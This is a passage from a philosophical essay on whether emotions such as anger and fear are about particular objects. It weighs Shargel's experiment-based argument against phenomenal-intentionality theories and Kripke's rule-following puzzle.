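Other researchers manipulated mood directly. In 2017, Yap and colleagues published nine tests of whether mood affects judgements of life satisfaction and happiness, with considerably larger samples than earlier studies. Most of the tests found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in the earlier studies. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* reports that mood manipulations made most participants feel better or worse but had little or no effect on what they reported about their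 work, health and personality. A few questions, such as one on job satisfaction, may have been exceptions, but with so many questions, some differences would probably appear by chance.

So mood probably has only a small effect on how people judge their own lives. This weakens the best-known evidence for general influence, but we can't conclude much from it about anger and fear, or about other kinds of judgement. People know a good deal about their own lives, and a passing feeling may have more influence when they have to guess at something unfamiliar.

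Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, found that fearful people were more pessimistic about unrelated future events and angry people more optimistic. Since both emotions are unpleasant, a general bad mood can't explain the difference. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* (2025) reports a replication, with 780 participants, of three of the same researchers' later experiments. The results supported their theory about optimism overall, and about positive and ambiguous events, but not about negative events or willingness to take risks. These experiments measured how prone people are to an emotion rather than how they felt at that moment, so they are only indirect evidence about how Susan's anger affects her on the afternoon of the argument.

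### Over-correction

Shargel relies mainly on a different set of experiments, reported by DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2000) in *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood*. Earlier work had found that people in a bad mood think bad events are more likely. DeSteno and colleagues found that this effect is specific to the emotion. Sadness, for instance, makes sad events seem more likely, and anger does the same for events that would make people angry.

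In the fourth study, as Shargel describes it, participants first wrote about an event that had made them very angry, sad or happy. They then filled in a questionnaire to check whether the emotion had returned. Finally, they estimated how often various things happen, including how many of the 50,000 students at Ohio State would lose a close friend or relative within a year, and how many of 20,000 drivers would be sharply cut off by another driver that day.

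The experimenters also used a personality scale called Need for Cognition, which measures how willing people are to do demanding mental work. Participants with low scores showed the expected bias, with sad people overestimating losses and angry people overestimating offences. Participants with high scores tended to show the opposite bias, giving lower estimates of losses when they were sad.

Suppose that a student in a neutral mood would guess that 1,000 of the 50,000 will lose someone close, and that sadness would raise her guess to 1,300 (these numbers are invented). If people treat their feelings as information, she can use her sadness and answer 1,300, disregard it and answer 1,000, or partly disregard it and answer somewhere in between. This does not explain why she would give an answer below 1,000, such as 800.

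DeSteno and colleagues proposed that the emotion affects the estimate automatically and that people then correct for it if they think it is irrelevant. The student first thinks of 1,300, suspects that her sadness has inflated the number, and lowers it. She can't tell how much her sadness added, so she may subtract 500 and end up at 800. A student who dislikes mental effort leaves the number at 1,300.

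This explanation fits both groups, but the over-correction is not conclusive evidence for it. A thoughtful student might lower her estimate because she *believes* that sadness makes her gloomy, even if it had no effect on her first guess. Only the less thoughtful students' results are direct evidence that emotions have an effect, and Shargel admits that the older theory can explain those too, by supposing that these students never asked whether their feelings were relevant. The experimenters also couldn't assign people to a high or low Need for Cognition, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, automatic influence followed by correction explains the whole pattern, whereas the older theory needs a further assumption to explain the lower estimates.

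Shargel also concludes that if Susan's anger affects her automatically, and she then holds back with Sue because Sue did nothing much wrong, she will seem to be angry only at Janet. The difference in how she treats the two women comes from the correction, not the anger. He suggests that this is also why people distinguish emotions from moods. We call a feeling an emotion when we know where it came from and make the effort to correct for it, which confines its effects to one target, and a mood when we don't and its effects spread.

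### The comparison that nobody made

In the fourth study, the experimenters asked about losses, offences and benefits in general. As Shargel describes them, none of the questions was about the event that had caused the participant's emotion. An angry participant might have written about a flatmate who stole from her, but the experimenters asked her about drivers on the highway.

This matters because D compares the effect of her anger on the flatmate with its effect on other offenders, and the study provides only the second number. Suppose her anger raises her hostility to other offenders by 2 points. If it also raises her hostility to the flatmate by 2 points, D is 0 and Shargel is right. If it raises that hostility by 6 points, D is 4 and he is wrong. The study's results would be the same in both cases.

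The study is therefore good evidence that emotions have a general influence, but it can't rule out an object-specific one as well. The same limitation applies to any experiment that measures only *incidental* emotion, meaning emotion whose source is unrelated to what the person is judging.

In a better experiment, someone would insult the participant, who would later have a chance to be rude to that person or to a stranger who had been just as annoying to somebody else. The experiment would also need participants who knew about the insult but had calmed down, to separate the effect of the anger from that of the belief. If anger increased rudeness to both people by the same amount, that would be strong evidence for Shargel's view.

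Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock did something close to this in 1999. Participants became angry watching a film of a violent crime, then judged people in unrelated cases of wrongdoing. Anger made them more punitive towards these people if the criminal in the film had gone unpunished, but not if he had been punished. The effect of their anger on other judgments therefore depended on what had happened to one particular man, which counts against the view that anger affects how people judge all offenders alike, regardless of its source. Shargel could reply that the difference comes from a desire to see justice done, which the punishment satisfied, and that the anger only strengthened this desire.

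### Main effects and side effects

Shargel considers a similar objection and calls it perhaps the most persuasive defence of the ordinary view. A critic can accept that Susan's anger makes her less tolerant of Sue, but regard this as a side effect and hold that the anger mainly affects how she treats Janet. In another version, the argument left Susan with two states, anger at Janet and a bad mood, and only the mood affects how she treats Sue.

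Shargel replies that his theory is simpler. Both he and his critics accept a process with general effects and a correction process, but his critics add a third process with object-specific effects. If two processes explain everything that three do, we have no reason to believe in the third.

The experiments did not look for object-specific effects. If they had, and had found nothing left to explain, this would be a good reply. A doctor who has tested a drug only on headaches can't argue that it is simpler to suppose it does nothing for fevers. Shargel partly concedes this when he invites critics to propose phenomena he can't explain, and he devotes much of his paper to showing that his two processes, together with ordinary beliefs and desires, can account for emotional behaviour outside the laboratory.

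### Fleeing the spider

David is typing at his desk when he notices a giant spider and runs away. If his fear is not about the spider, we need another explanation for why he runs from it and not from the desk lamp.

According to Shargel, David has a standing desire to avoid harm, even when he feels no fear. A relaxed driver listening to music, for example, still avoids steering into a tree. Fear only makes this desire stronger. The desire then combines with David's beliefs about what is dangerous and how to get away from it, and these beliefs direct him away from the spider.

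Shargel compares fear to hunger, which is a general state that strengthens the desire to eat. When we say someone is hungry for ice cream, it is the desire, not the hunger, that is for ice cream. People on diets know they can want ice cream without being hungry.

The explanation works well for David if he thinks the spider might bite him. It works less well for people with a phobia, who may sincerely say that a house spider is harmless and still be unable to stay in the room with it. A desire to avoid harm can't explain why they leave if they believe there is no harm to avoid. Shargel might answer that the spider *seems* dangerous to them, just as two lines can seem unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. He does say that fear influences our judgement of anything that seems dangerous. But then something in these people represents the spider as dangerous even though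 they believe it is harmless, and many philosophers would say this representation is part of the fear.

Shargel's account makes a testable prediction. If David's fear strengthens a general desire to avoid harm, he should also be more careful than usual when stepping over a frayed electrical cable on his way out. If he tramples on the cable in his hurry to leave, that would count against the account, unless he failed to notice it.

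### Why emotions would seem to have objects

If emotions have no objects, people are wrong about their own emotions every day, and Shargel accepts that he has to explain this mistake. Part of his explanation is that the spider is usually the only thing in the room that looks dangerous, so a fear that would affect David's response to any danger shows up only in his response to the spider.

Another source of the mistake is that words like "afraid" can describe either a present state or a tendency. A woman who is afraid of spiders is disposed to become frightened when she sees or imagines one, but she isn't frightened while she is asleep. This disposition does concern spiders, since spiders set it off and kittens don't. Shargel thinks we wrongly transfer the object from the disposition to the fear that results. He treats Lex Luthor's fear of Superman in the same way.

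Attributing an object to our anger also has practical uses. People tolerate Susan's anger if she directs it at Janet, but she will look like a jerk if she takes it out on Sue. To avoid this, she has to keep track of where her anger came from, and "I'm angry at Janet" is a convenient way to do so. Shargel can state the rule without mentioning objects: anger caused by a thought about one person shouldn't affect how you treat someone who had no part in it. The same habit helps people regulate other feelings. Suppose Joanne loses her job and becomes sad. Sadness may make her usefully cautious about her career, but it could also lead her to turn down an invitation she would have enjoyed. Telling herself that she is sad about the job makes it easier to set the sadness aside when the invitation arrives.

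The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued against treating objects as causes in this way. If the object of an emotion were just its cause, we would have to form hypotheses to work out what we were afraid of, and often we obviously don't have to. The object and the cause can also differ. In an example from Julien Deonna and Klaus Scherer, rumours that an elephant has escaped from the zoo cause a man's fear, but he is afraid of the elephant.

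Shargel answers the elephant case by saying that we take an emotion to be about whatever the *thought* that caused it was about. The rumours made the man imagine an elephant rampaging through the town, and imagining this frightened him. This account also covers fear of future events, which can't cause anything now, though people can think about them now. Shargel answers Kenny by accepting the conclusion that Kenny found absurd. He says that we do work out the objects of our emotions by tentative hypothesis, and that we sometimes get them wrong.

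This last answer seems too strong. The experiments show that it takes effort to stop an emotion from affecting unrelated judgements, not that it takes effort to know what the emotion is about. The participants who wrote about a bereavement presumably knew why they were sad, whether or not they corrected for it.

### Emotions that generalise

Natural selection could have favoured emotions even if they affect everything of a kind, because undirected states can be useful, as we saw with the monkey that freezes when any predator appears. Deonna and Scherer ask why such an important mechanism would be so sensitive to irrelevant noise, but Shargel points out that emotions are often brief and that their causes are often close by. If fear lasts for a minute and the spider that caused it stays in the room that long, a general readiness to avoid danger will mostly be a readiness to avoid the spider.

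Shargel also points out that when a person is angry, his body changes in ways that make aggression of any kind more effective, and his face and posture signal that he is ready to fight. A pounding heart helps him against one opponent as much as another. Shargel thinks it makes sense for an angry person's decisions to be equally general. Someone who thinks emotions have objects can answer that a body prepared for a fight still has to be directed at someone, and that anger may direct it as well as prepare it. Many psychologists describe anger as giving priority to punishing whoever took something from us, and punishing the wrong person wouldn't achieve this.

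Research on animals gives Shargel some support. In 2014 the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed several features by which researchers could recognise emotional states in other species without knowing what the animals feel. The state should vary in intensity, be positive or negative, and outlast whatever set it off. It should also *generalise*, meaning that a state produced in one situation affects what the animal does in another. Reflexes don't generalise. A puff of air makes a rabbit blink, but the blink doesn't change how it behaves at its food bowl.

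In 2015 William Gibson, Anderson and their colleagues looked for these features in fruit flies by repeatedly passing a shadow over them. The flies moved faster and hopped. Hungry flies also scattered from their food, and they took longer to return after more shadows. The researchers interpreted the scattering as a sign that the state was unpleasant and that its effects carried over to feeding.

If Anderson and Adolphs are right, a state counts as an emotion partly because it influences many kinds of behaviour. On the usual view, by contrast, Susan's anger is malfunctioning when it makes her rude to Sue. But a state can generalise and still have an object, because it can affect responses to many things while affecting responses to one of them most. The flies' state might have been about the shadow even though it also disturbed their feeding. We could test this by checking whether repeated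 shadows make flies more sensitive to shadows than to other threats, such as a sudden gust of air, after allowing for how strongly they normally respond to each.

### Could even moods be directed?

Many of Shargel's opponents define emotions as directed at objects. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum treat emotions as judgements, so that Susan's anger at Janet is, roughly, a judgement that Janet has wronged her. Others compare emotions to perceptions and say that fear presents its object as dangerous, much as sight presents a tomato as red. Both kinds of theory make it easy to explain how fear can be fitting or unfitting, because fear can be right or wrong about its object.

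Shargel replies that judgements and perceptions normally affect behaviour in ways that depend on their content. If Susan's anger is a judgement about Janet, it should affect how she treats Janet in particular. These theories therefore predict the object-specific influence that the experiments did not measure, and a proper comparison would test them as well as Shargel's view. A third group of philosophers holds that emotional responses can't all be treated alike. *The intentionality of emotions and the possibility of unconscious emotions* (2022) notes that some responses seem to be emotions although we are not fully aware of them. One option is to deny that these responses have objects, which means giving up the idea that all emotions do.

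Some philosophers say that moods have objects too. On one version of this view, a depressed person's mood is about the world as a whole, which seems bleak to him. On another, moods represent qualities such as bleakness without attributing them to anything.

The experiments can't easily refute these views, because the views predict the same behaviour as Shargel's. A gloomy mood should affect judgements of everything, whether it is about everything or about nothing. Either way, D would be 0 for any two things we compared.

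The effects of mood are not quite so uniform. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment that put people in a pleasant or an unpleasant room and then asked about their lives and their housing. People in the unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but *more* satisfied with their housing. The most likely explanation is that their own homes seemed nicer in comparison with the room. If so, this apparently object-specific effect came from seeing the room, not from the mood it produced.

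The same ambiguity affects emotions. Anger raises people's estimates of how likely offences are, and sadness does the same for losses, but neither simply makes everything look worse. This evidence, from DeSteno and colleagues, suggests that anger has an influence specific to offences, as opposed to misfortunes in general. By Shargel's own criterion, this is some reason to think that anger is about offence in general, a possibility he leaves open.

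Shargel returned to this question in *An Enactivist Theory of Emotional Content*, a 2018 chapter with the philosopher Jesse Prinz. They argue that emotions do have a kind of content, which comes from how emotions change the possibilities for action. An angry person's body is ready to attack, so attacking becomes a new option, and one he feels pressed to take. This gives anger content without requiring it to describe anyone as an offender. But it doesn't obviously give anger a particular object, since a man who is ready to attack could attack whoever is nearest.

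## Consciousness as the criterion

If we ask Susan whom she is angry with, she will say "Janet" at once, without comparing how she has treated Janet and Sue. It feels to her as though her anger is about Janet. Some philosophers think Susan is right to rely on this feeling, because they think that what a state is about depends on what it is like to be in it.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is what it is like to be in a mental state, such as seeing red or having a toothache. *Phenomenal intentionality* is aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in it.

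### Three claims about experience

Philosophers who connect aboutness with consciousness make at least three different claims.

- Some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them.
- All original aboutness comes from consciousness, so anything unconscious is about something only because of its connections to conscious states.
- We can tell directly from our experience what our states are about.

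Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. She might think that an experience of a red cube is automatically about a red cube, but that Jane's belief is about rain because of the belief's effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), the first claim has too many supporters to list.

The claim about original aboutness has two versions. On the moderate version, unconscious states can be about things, but they derive their aboutness from conscious ones. On the strong version, only conscious states are about anything. Kriegel (2013) thinks Brentano probably held the strong version.

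The claim that we can tell directly what our states are about concerns knowledge, and doesn't follow from the other claims. David Pitt argues that we can tell directly which thought we are having, and that this is possible only if each thought has a distinctive feel that makes it the thought it is. Joseph Levine replies that we might form an accurate belief about the thought without inferring it from anything. Horgan and Tienson (2002), well-known defenders of phenomenal intentionality, allow that people can be mistaken about their own states, and that some animals may have conscious states that are about things without having any beliefs about those states.

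### Horgan and Tienson's duplicates

Horgan and Tienson's argument starts with your *phenomenal duplicate*, a creature whose experience throughout its life is exactly like yours. Nothing else about it has to match, so it could be a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer.

1. Your perceptual experiences and your duplicate's are accurate under the same conditions.
2. So you and your duplicate have the same perceptual beliefs.
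3. So you also share many beliefs, wishes and other thoughts about things that neither of you is perceiving.
4. You and your duplicate need have nothing in common except experience, so experience alone is enough for these states to be about things.

When you seem to see a crooked picture, your experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of you and it is crooked. The same goes for your duplicate in the vat. Its experience is inaccurate, but it could be inaccurate only if it presented things as being a certain way. If you check the picture with a level, your duplicate will have an experience of doing the same and getting the same result.

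Your duplicate also accepts what it seems to see, and accepting it feels the same as it does to you. Finally, it wonders whether to cook meatloaf for dinner and thinks there is beer in the fridge. Horgan and Tienson claim that such thoughts have a feel of their own, beyond any words or images that go with them. They give the example of "Visiting relatives can be boring", which sounds the same but is experienced differently depending on whether we hear it as a remark about relatives who visit or about going to visit them.

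The argument is most convincing about perception. It is more doubtful that thoughts have a feel of their own. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, reported trying the experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and images from a speech on CNN came with the thought. He then doodled, wandered around the room and thought the same thing again, but this time noticed nothing distinctively Bush-like. Horgan and Tienson had written that the feel of a thought is something "you cannot miss if you simply pay attention", but Wilson paid attention and either missed it or had no such feel to notice.

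His result doesn't refute every version of the theory, because several different feels might each be enough for the same content. But Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that experience and content have to vary together in a way that Horgan and Tienson haven't established. They doubt that experience determines even perceptual beliefs. A man can look at a frozen pond and feel quite sure that the ice will hold, yet nothing will make him step onto it. Horgan and Tienson say that a duplicate's beliefs feel as if they have the right effects, but a belief can feel as if it guides you without actually doing so.

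Horgan and Tienson accept that experience also doesn't determine which particular thing a state is about. In their example, Alfred and Bertrand look at different barns, and each says "That's an old barn." Even if their experiences are exactly alike, whether each man's remark is true depends on the age of the barn he is looking at. Experience determines what a barn has to be like, and each man's surroundings determine which barn he is talking about. One objection in *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) is that Horgan and Tienson don't make clear enough what kind of content experience is meant to determine.

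Suppose that a woman in another town has exactly the same experiences as Susan but has argued with a different Janet. The two women's anger feels the same, but if it is about anyone, it is about different people. Susan's feelings might make her anger be about whoever insulted her, but they can't by themselves make it about this Janet in particular.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Conscious experience might settle questions that behaviour leaves open. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so it is hard to see how anyone's behaviour around rabbits could show that he was thinking of one and not the other. Horgan and Tienson say there is plainly a fact about which he is thinking of, because the two thoughts feel different.

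Saul Kripke describes an operation, "quus", that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a child has never added larger numbers, her behaviour so far doesn't show that she means plus rather than quus. We could test her on larger numbers, but we could then invent another operation that differs from plus only for numbers too large for her to reach. If she does mean plus, something other than her behaviour seems to make it so.

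Adam Pautz, who accepts a form of phenomenal intentionality, objects to relying on such cases. The argument assumes that all the physical facts together leave it open whether the child means plus. If her experience settles this, then the physical facts must leave her experience open too, which is dualism. People who think experience depends entirely on the brain will therefore reject the argument. It is also hard to believe that working out 2 plus 3 feels any different from working out 2 quus 3.

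### Searle's connection principle

Mental states represent things under some aspects and not others, a feature that Searle (1990) calls *aspectual shape* in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*. For example, an ancient Greek could want to see Hesperus without wanting to see Phosphorus, although both are Venus. Searle's argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
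2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle calls his conclusion the *connection principle*, and usually states it as the claim that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. He defends the second premise by arguing that no facts about neurons or behaviour determine an aspectual shape. But Lex Luthor is ready to run from Superman and not from Clark Kent, and this difference in behaviour reflects how he represents the man. Searle could answer that behaviour doesn't always distinguish one aspectual shape from another, since a chemist who wants a glass of water will do the same things whether she wants it as water or as H2O. When she is asleep, though, it is much less obvious that she has to want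 it as one rather than the other.

The principle would have large consequences for psychology, because cognitive scientists explain how we see and speak by appealing to rules that nobody could become aware of following. Searle thinks that such rules are not in the mind at all, and that the real explanation is in the neurons. Fodor and Lepore reply in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that his only argument is that he can't think of anything besides potential consciousness that would distinguish real aboutness from the fake kind, which is a weak reason to reject a successful science.

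The phrase "in principle" also causes a problem. Searle allows that some blockage could stop a person's desire for water from ever becoming conscious. He thinks it would still be a desire for water, because the same brain state produces a conscious desire in other people. Ned Block replied with an example from pronunciation. Many English speakers use a hard "ng" in "finger" and a soft one in "singer". If we tell them that to "bling" is to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", with a soft "ng". They seem to be following a rule without being aware of it. Block imagines people who follow the rule consciously and whose brains are in the same state as ours when they do. By Searle's reasoning, our own use of the rule is then accessible in principle and merely blocked. The same argument would work for any unconscious rule a psychologist proposed, so the connection principle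 would exclude nothing.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

When the retired teacher is asleep, she still believes that a man called Hale once owned her house. She has no conscious experience of believing it at the time, so anyone who bases aboutness on consciousness has to account for her case.

Searle answers that the sleeping teacher's belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts about Hale. Angela Mendelovici accepts the strong version of the theory and denies that the teacher is in any state about Hale. On her view, the teacher is merely disposed to get into one. Mendelovici also thinks that the feel of conscious thoughts has too little detail to account for everything we take them to be about. She says that they represent the rest only in a derived sense, which is not genuine aboutness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute about the sleeping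 teacher is partly verbal. Searle and Mendelovici agree that the teacher has the disposition, but disagree about whether to call it an intentional state.

Uriah Kriegel's answer is that the teacher's belief is about Hale if an imaginary *ideal interpreter* would be disposed to say so. This interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world except what unconscious states are about. The interpreter's own judgement would be conscious, so the aboutness of the teacher's belief still comes from consciousness, though it seems wrong that it should come from somebody else's. But the interpreter would presumably consider what the teacher would tell a neighbour and how she would react to an old letter to Mr Hale. For unconscious beliefs, then, Kriegel's theory and a behavioural test should usually give the same answer.

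### Cases that divide the two criteria

| Case | Influence specific to an object | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather Watchers | on thought only | yes |
| Unconscious prejudice | yes | no |
| Blindsight | yes, within limits | apparently none |
| Behavioural duplicate | yes | none |

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the weather. They have thoughts and wishes about it, but they can't do anything and aren't even disposed to. Unlike a paralysed person, who would move if she could, they never had the equipment for moving.

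Anyone who requires an influence on *behaviour* must deny that these creatures have thoughts about the weather, which is hard to accept about a creature that longs for rain and is disappointed when none comes. Shargel can avoid this because he counts effects on thought, and a Watcher who longs for rain will attend to dark clouds. But he expects such effects to show in behaviour at least sometimes, so he must treat the Watchers as an exception. Strawson must allow that a desire need not dispose anyone to do anything. This is easier to accept than it sounds, since Jane can want her grandfather to have had a happy childhood even though she can do nothing about it.

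To get a real disagreement, we have to remove the effects on thought too. Suppose a Watcher hopes for rain and is then disappointed, but both states arose by chance, so the hope did not cause the disappointment. The hope then fails Shargel's test completely. Horgan and Tienson would presumably say that it is still about rain because it feels exactly like a hope for rain, though they also require a rich network of actual and possible experiences around it. Intuitions about such a strange creature are weak evidence either way.

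Unconscious prejudice is a familiar case in which behaviour seems to conflict with conscious thought. Peacocke has discussed the objection that someone disposed to think something consciously may still not believe it if he doesn't behave accordingly. Suppose a teacher sincerely says, and consciously thinks, that girls are as good at physics as boys. We give him copies of the same essay under different names, and he marks it lower whenever the name is a girl's. His marking gives us reason to say that he believes girls are worse at physics, though a dislike of teaching girls might produce the same marks. If we do attribute that belief to him, we have to accept that he is wrong about his own mind or that he has two conflicting beliefs.

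Searle's principle suggests the opposite answer. The teacher believes what he is disposed to think, and whatever lowers the marks isn't a belief if he could never become aware of it. This preserves his authority about his own opinions, but it replaces the ordinary explanation of his marking with a fact about his neurons. The ordinary explanation seems too useful to give up, because it also predicts whom he will choose for the physics team.

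People with *blindsight* have damage to the visual part of the brain and say they see nothing in some region in front of them. When experimenters press them to guess what is there, they often do much better than chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes as blindsight a case from a study of visual neglect, a related condition in which brain damage makes a person overlook one side of what is in front of her. Experimenters showed a patient two drawings of a house that were identical except that one house was on fire. She insisted that the drawings were the same, but when asked which house she would rather live in, she tended to choose the one that wasn't burning.

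If we go by the effects, some state of hers was about the fire, or at least about something wrong with that house. We can't tell which from a single preference. The state also influenced her much less than an ordinary belief would have, since she never mentioned the flames. Someone who goes by conscious experience must either deny that she was in any state about the fire or explain how that state got its aboutness from conscious ones.

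He could also say that she did have an experience of the flames but didn't notice the experience. David Bourget and Pitt think that we may have experiences we are unaware of. This preserves the link between aboutness and consciousness, but it requires giving up the claim that we can tell directly what our states are about. If the patient can be wrong about whether she sees a fire, Susan can be wrong about whether her anger is about Janet.

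The last case is a *zombie*, the philosophers' term for a duplicate of Sam that does everything she does but has no experience. It fetches the pen from the desk just as she does, so it passes Shargel's test. If passing the test is all there is to having a belief, the zombie has beliefs. This is odd but not absurd, since most of Sam's beliefs involve no experience most of the time either. It is harder to accept that the zombie is afraid of bears.

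Philosophers who think that aboutness requires consciousness must say that the zombie has no belief about the pen, even though we can predict its movements by supposing that it does. They then have to explain what the aboutness of Sam's belief contributes to her movements, which are the same as the zombie's. Kriegel can avoid this problem, because his ideal interpreter might attribute beliefs to the zombie too. If we use behaviour only as evidence of belief, the zombie is no more of a problem than Block's look-up-table machine, since evidence can mislead.

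### Shargel's answers

Shargel's argument from natural selection is one of his two short answers to people who think the right feeling is enough to give a state an object. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept the argument and add that conscious states evolved because of what they cause, so it doesn't show that aboutness has nothing to do with experience. It is a better reason to doubt that many states feel as if they are about something without affecting what we do.

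Epiphenomenalists would resist even this, because they think consciousness causes nothing. But William James pointed out that burns hurt and food is pleasant to a hungry person. If pain and pleasure had no effects, it would be a coincidence that they match what is bad and good for us so well.

Shargel also answers that it would be surprising if emotions had objects but lacked the object-specific effects that beliefs have. This doesn't prove that emotions have no objects, because they differ from beliefs in other ways. But if the experiments do show that only Susan's belief about Janet affects how she treats Janet, anyone who says that her anger is about Janet in the same sense would have to explain why the anger has no such effect.

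A philosopher who thinks that aboutness consists in experience can still use Shargel's test as evidence of aboutness, just as we treat a wince as evidence of pain. On this view, we have no evidence about the Weather Watchers and misleading evidence about the zombie. This sensible position makes most of the dispute irrelevant to an observer who wants to know what someone else is thinking. The dispute still matters when people report on themselves. If Susan feels that her anger is about Janet, but careful experiments show that it affects Janet and Sue equally, we have to decide whether to trust her feeling or the experiments.

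Susan's report is weaker evidence than it seems. She is probably thinking about Janet while she feels angry, and that thought really is about Janet. She could easily mistake the thought and the feeling for a single state. She could not make this mistake when asked about a toothache or the colour of the wall.

### Whiting and Mendelovici on how fear feels

Demian Whiting thinks this is how emotions come to seem directed. In *The feeling theory of emotion and the object-directed emotions* (2011), he argues that an emotion is just a feeling and has no object. When someone is afraid of a dog, the perception or thought that causes the fear is about the dog, but the fear itself is not. He reaches Shargel's conclusion mainly by considering what emotions are like, without relying on psychological experiments.

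In *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, Mendelovici (2013) argues that the same sort of experience does have an object. She asks us to imagine seeing a dog and a raccoon, first while fearing the dog and then while fearing the raccoon. The animals look the same and our hearts pound just as hard in both cases, yet the experiences seem different. She explains this by saying that fear presents the dog, or the raccoon, as *scary*. Whiting could reply that we are paying more attention to one animal, or having different thoughts about it. Mendelovici grants that such differences probably exist, but denies that they account for the whole contrast.

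Scariness, in her sense, is a simple quality that we seem to find in the dog itself, distinct from being dangerous or tending to frighten people. She thinks nothing in the world really has this quality, so fear always misrepresents its object. She compares fear to highlighting a line of text, which helps us find the words that matter to us even though they have no special property of importance. Likewise, seeing a dog as scary is useful if we mostly see dogs that way when they are likely to bite.

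The comparison makes Mendelovici's theory easier to test. If fear highlights the dog and not the raccoon, it should make us avoid the dog more than the raccoon, allowing for how we would treat each when calm. That is the object-specific influence Shargel looks for. Choosing consciousness as the criterion doesn't settle whether Susan's anger is about Janet, because a philosopher who starts from experience can either predict such an influence, as Mendelovici's theory seems to, or deny that emotions have objects, as Whiting does.

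### Pautz's mixed theory

Pautz's theory combines experience with interpretation. He thinks sensory experiences are about things because of what the experiences are like, but he doesn't extend this to beliefs, so his theory doesn't require Wilson's thought about George Bush to have a feel of its own. Instead, it builds up the content of a belief in stages.

1. A person's sensory experiences have their content in their own right.
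2. These experiences, and the causal roles they play inside her, determine what it is rational for her to believe.
3. What it is rational for her to believe helps to determine what she does believe.
4. Causes outside her determine which particular things her beliefs are about.

When Jane looks out of the window, her experience presents a dark grey sky, which gives her a reason to expect rain but no reason to expect a burglar. It therefore makes more sense to interpret her as believing that it will rain than as believing that there is a burglar in the hall, although either belief could lead her to pick up an umbrella. Dennett also attributes the beliefs that it would be rational for Jane to have, but Pautz gives the content of her experience a basic role, prior to any interpretation of her.

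He also differs from Kriegel in taking the relevant experiences to be Jane's own. This better explains why her beliefs belong to her, but it also implies that the zombie has no beliefs, even if it reliably finds its pens. The sleeping teacher is no longer a problem, because a belief can make the best sense of her experiences and actions even when it has no feel at that moment.

Pautz's theory is harder to apply to a frog or a toad. We can count how often a toad turns towards a stripe, but we don't know what the stripe looks like to it, or whether it looks like anything. To use the theory, we would first have to find out what the toad experiences, and our main evidence for that is its behaviour.

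## Norms of correctness and rationality as the criterion

When a toad snaps behind a white stripe and catches nothing, we naturally say that it made a mistake, even if we don't know what the stripe looks like to the toad. Some philosophers think that a state is about something because of the possibility of getting something right or wrong, rather than because of experience or behaviour.

Philosophers have proposed two criteria for attributing intentional states. According to the *correctness criterion*, a state has content only if it can be correct or incorrect. Jane's belief that it will rain has a *correctness condition*, namely that it rains, but her headache has none. According to the *rationality criterion*, a creature has beliefs only if it is subject to standards of reason. If Jane expects rain, wants above all to stay dry and still leaves her umbrella at home, she is being unreasonable.

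An animal can meet the correctness criterion without meeting the rationality criterion. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to food, and a bee can send them to the wrong place, but we wouldn't call it unreasonable for doing so.

### Kripke's sum

In an argument he found in Wittgenstein and published in 1982, Kripke invented a function called "quus". It gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a pupil has never added a number as large as 57. Her teacher asks for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says she should have answered 5, because until now she has always used "plus" to mean quus. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes 125 the answer that fits what *she* meant. Her past answers don't settle this, because they were all correct for quus too.

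Kripke rejects the obvious reply that her meaning addition last week consisted in a disposition to say 125 if the teacher asked. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to add these numbers, but they still have a sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry, she will say that 68 + 57 is 115, and if she meant whatever she was disposed to say, 115 would be correct. Finally, even a perfectly reliable disposition determines only what she *will* say, whereas if she meant addition, she *ought* to say 125, whether or not she does.

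This matters for Shargel's criterion because it is based on what a state does or would do. The pupil's grasp of "plus" influences her answer whether or not she remembers to carry, and a list of these influences doesn't show which answers are mistakes. If content requires correctness conditions, there must be more to having content than having an object-specific influence.

Kripke's argument is much less threatening if we use behaviour only as evidence. A hundred correct sums are good evidence that the pupil means addition, even though they don't prove it. If we ask her to check her work and she finds a missing ten and changes 115 to 125, she is treating her first answer as a mistake, which she would have no reason to do if she meant an operation that gives 115. Kripke's sceptic could invent a deviant rule that fits her corrections too, but he could also invent a rival that fits the same data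 for any scientific theory that goes beyond its data.

### Ideal conditions and selected functions

One response to Kripke is to consider what the pupil would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and memory and no distractions. Kripke replies that we have no idea what someone with a vastly larger brain would say, and that she might go mad. We could stipulate that she makes no mistakes, but what counts as a mistake depends on what she means, which is what we were trying to explain.

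Fodor thought this was too strict, since physicists use the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would happen if molecules took up no space. But physicists can say what they are ignoring, such as the size of the molecules, without mentioning the law they want to state. Nobody can similarly list everything that can go wrong when people add.

Another response is to base correctness on function, as teleosemantics does. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, describes a thing's function as what it ought to do, which dispositions seem to leave out. Mann and Pain use teleosemantics to explain the honeybee's dance. The function of the bees that watch is to reach the food, and they can do this only if the dance corresponds to where the food is, so this correspondence determines whether the dance is correct.

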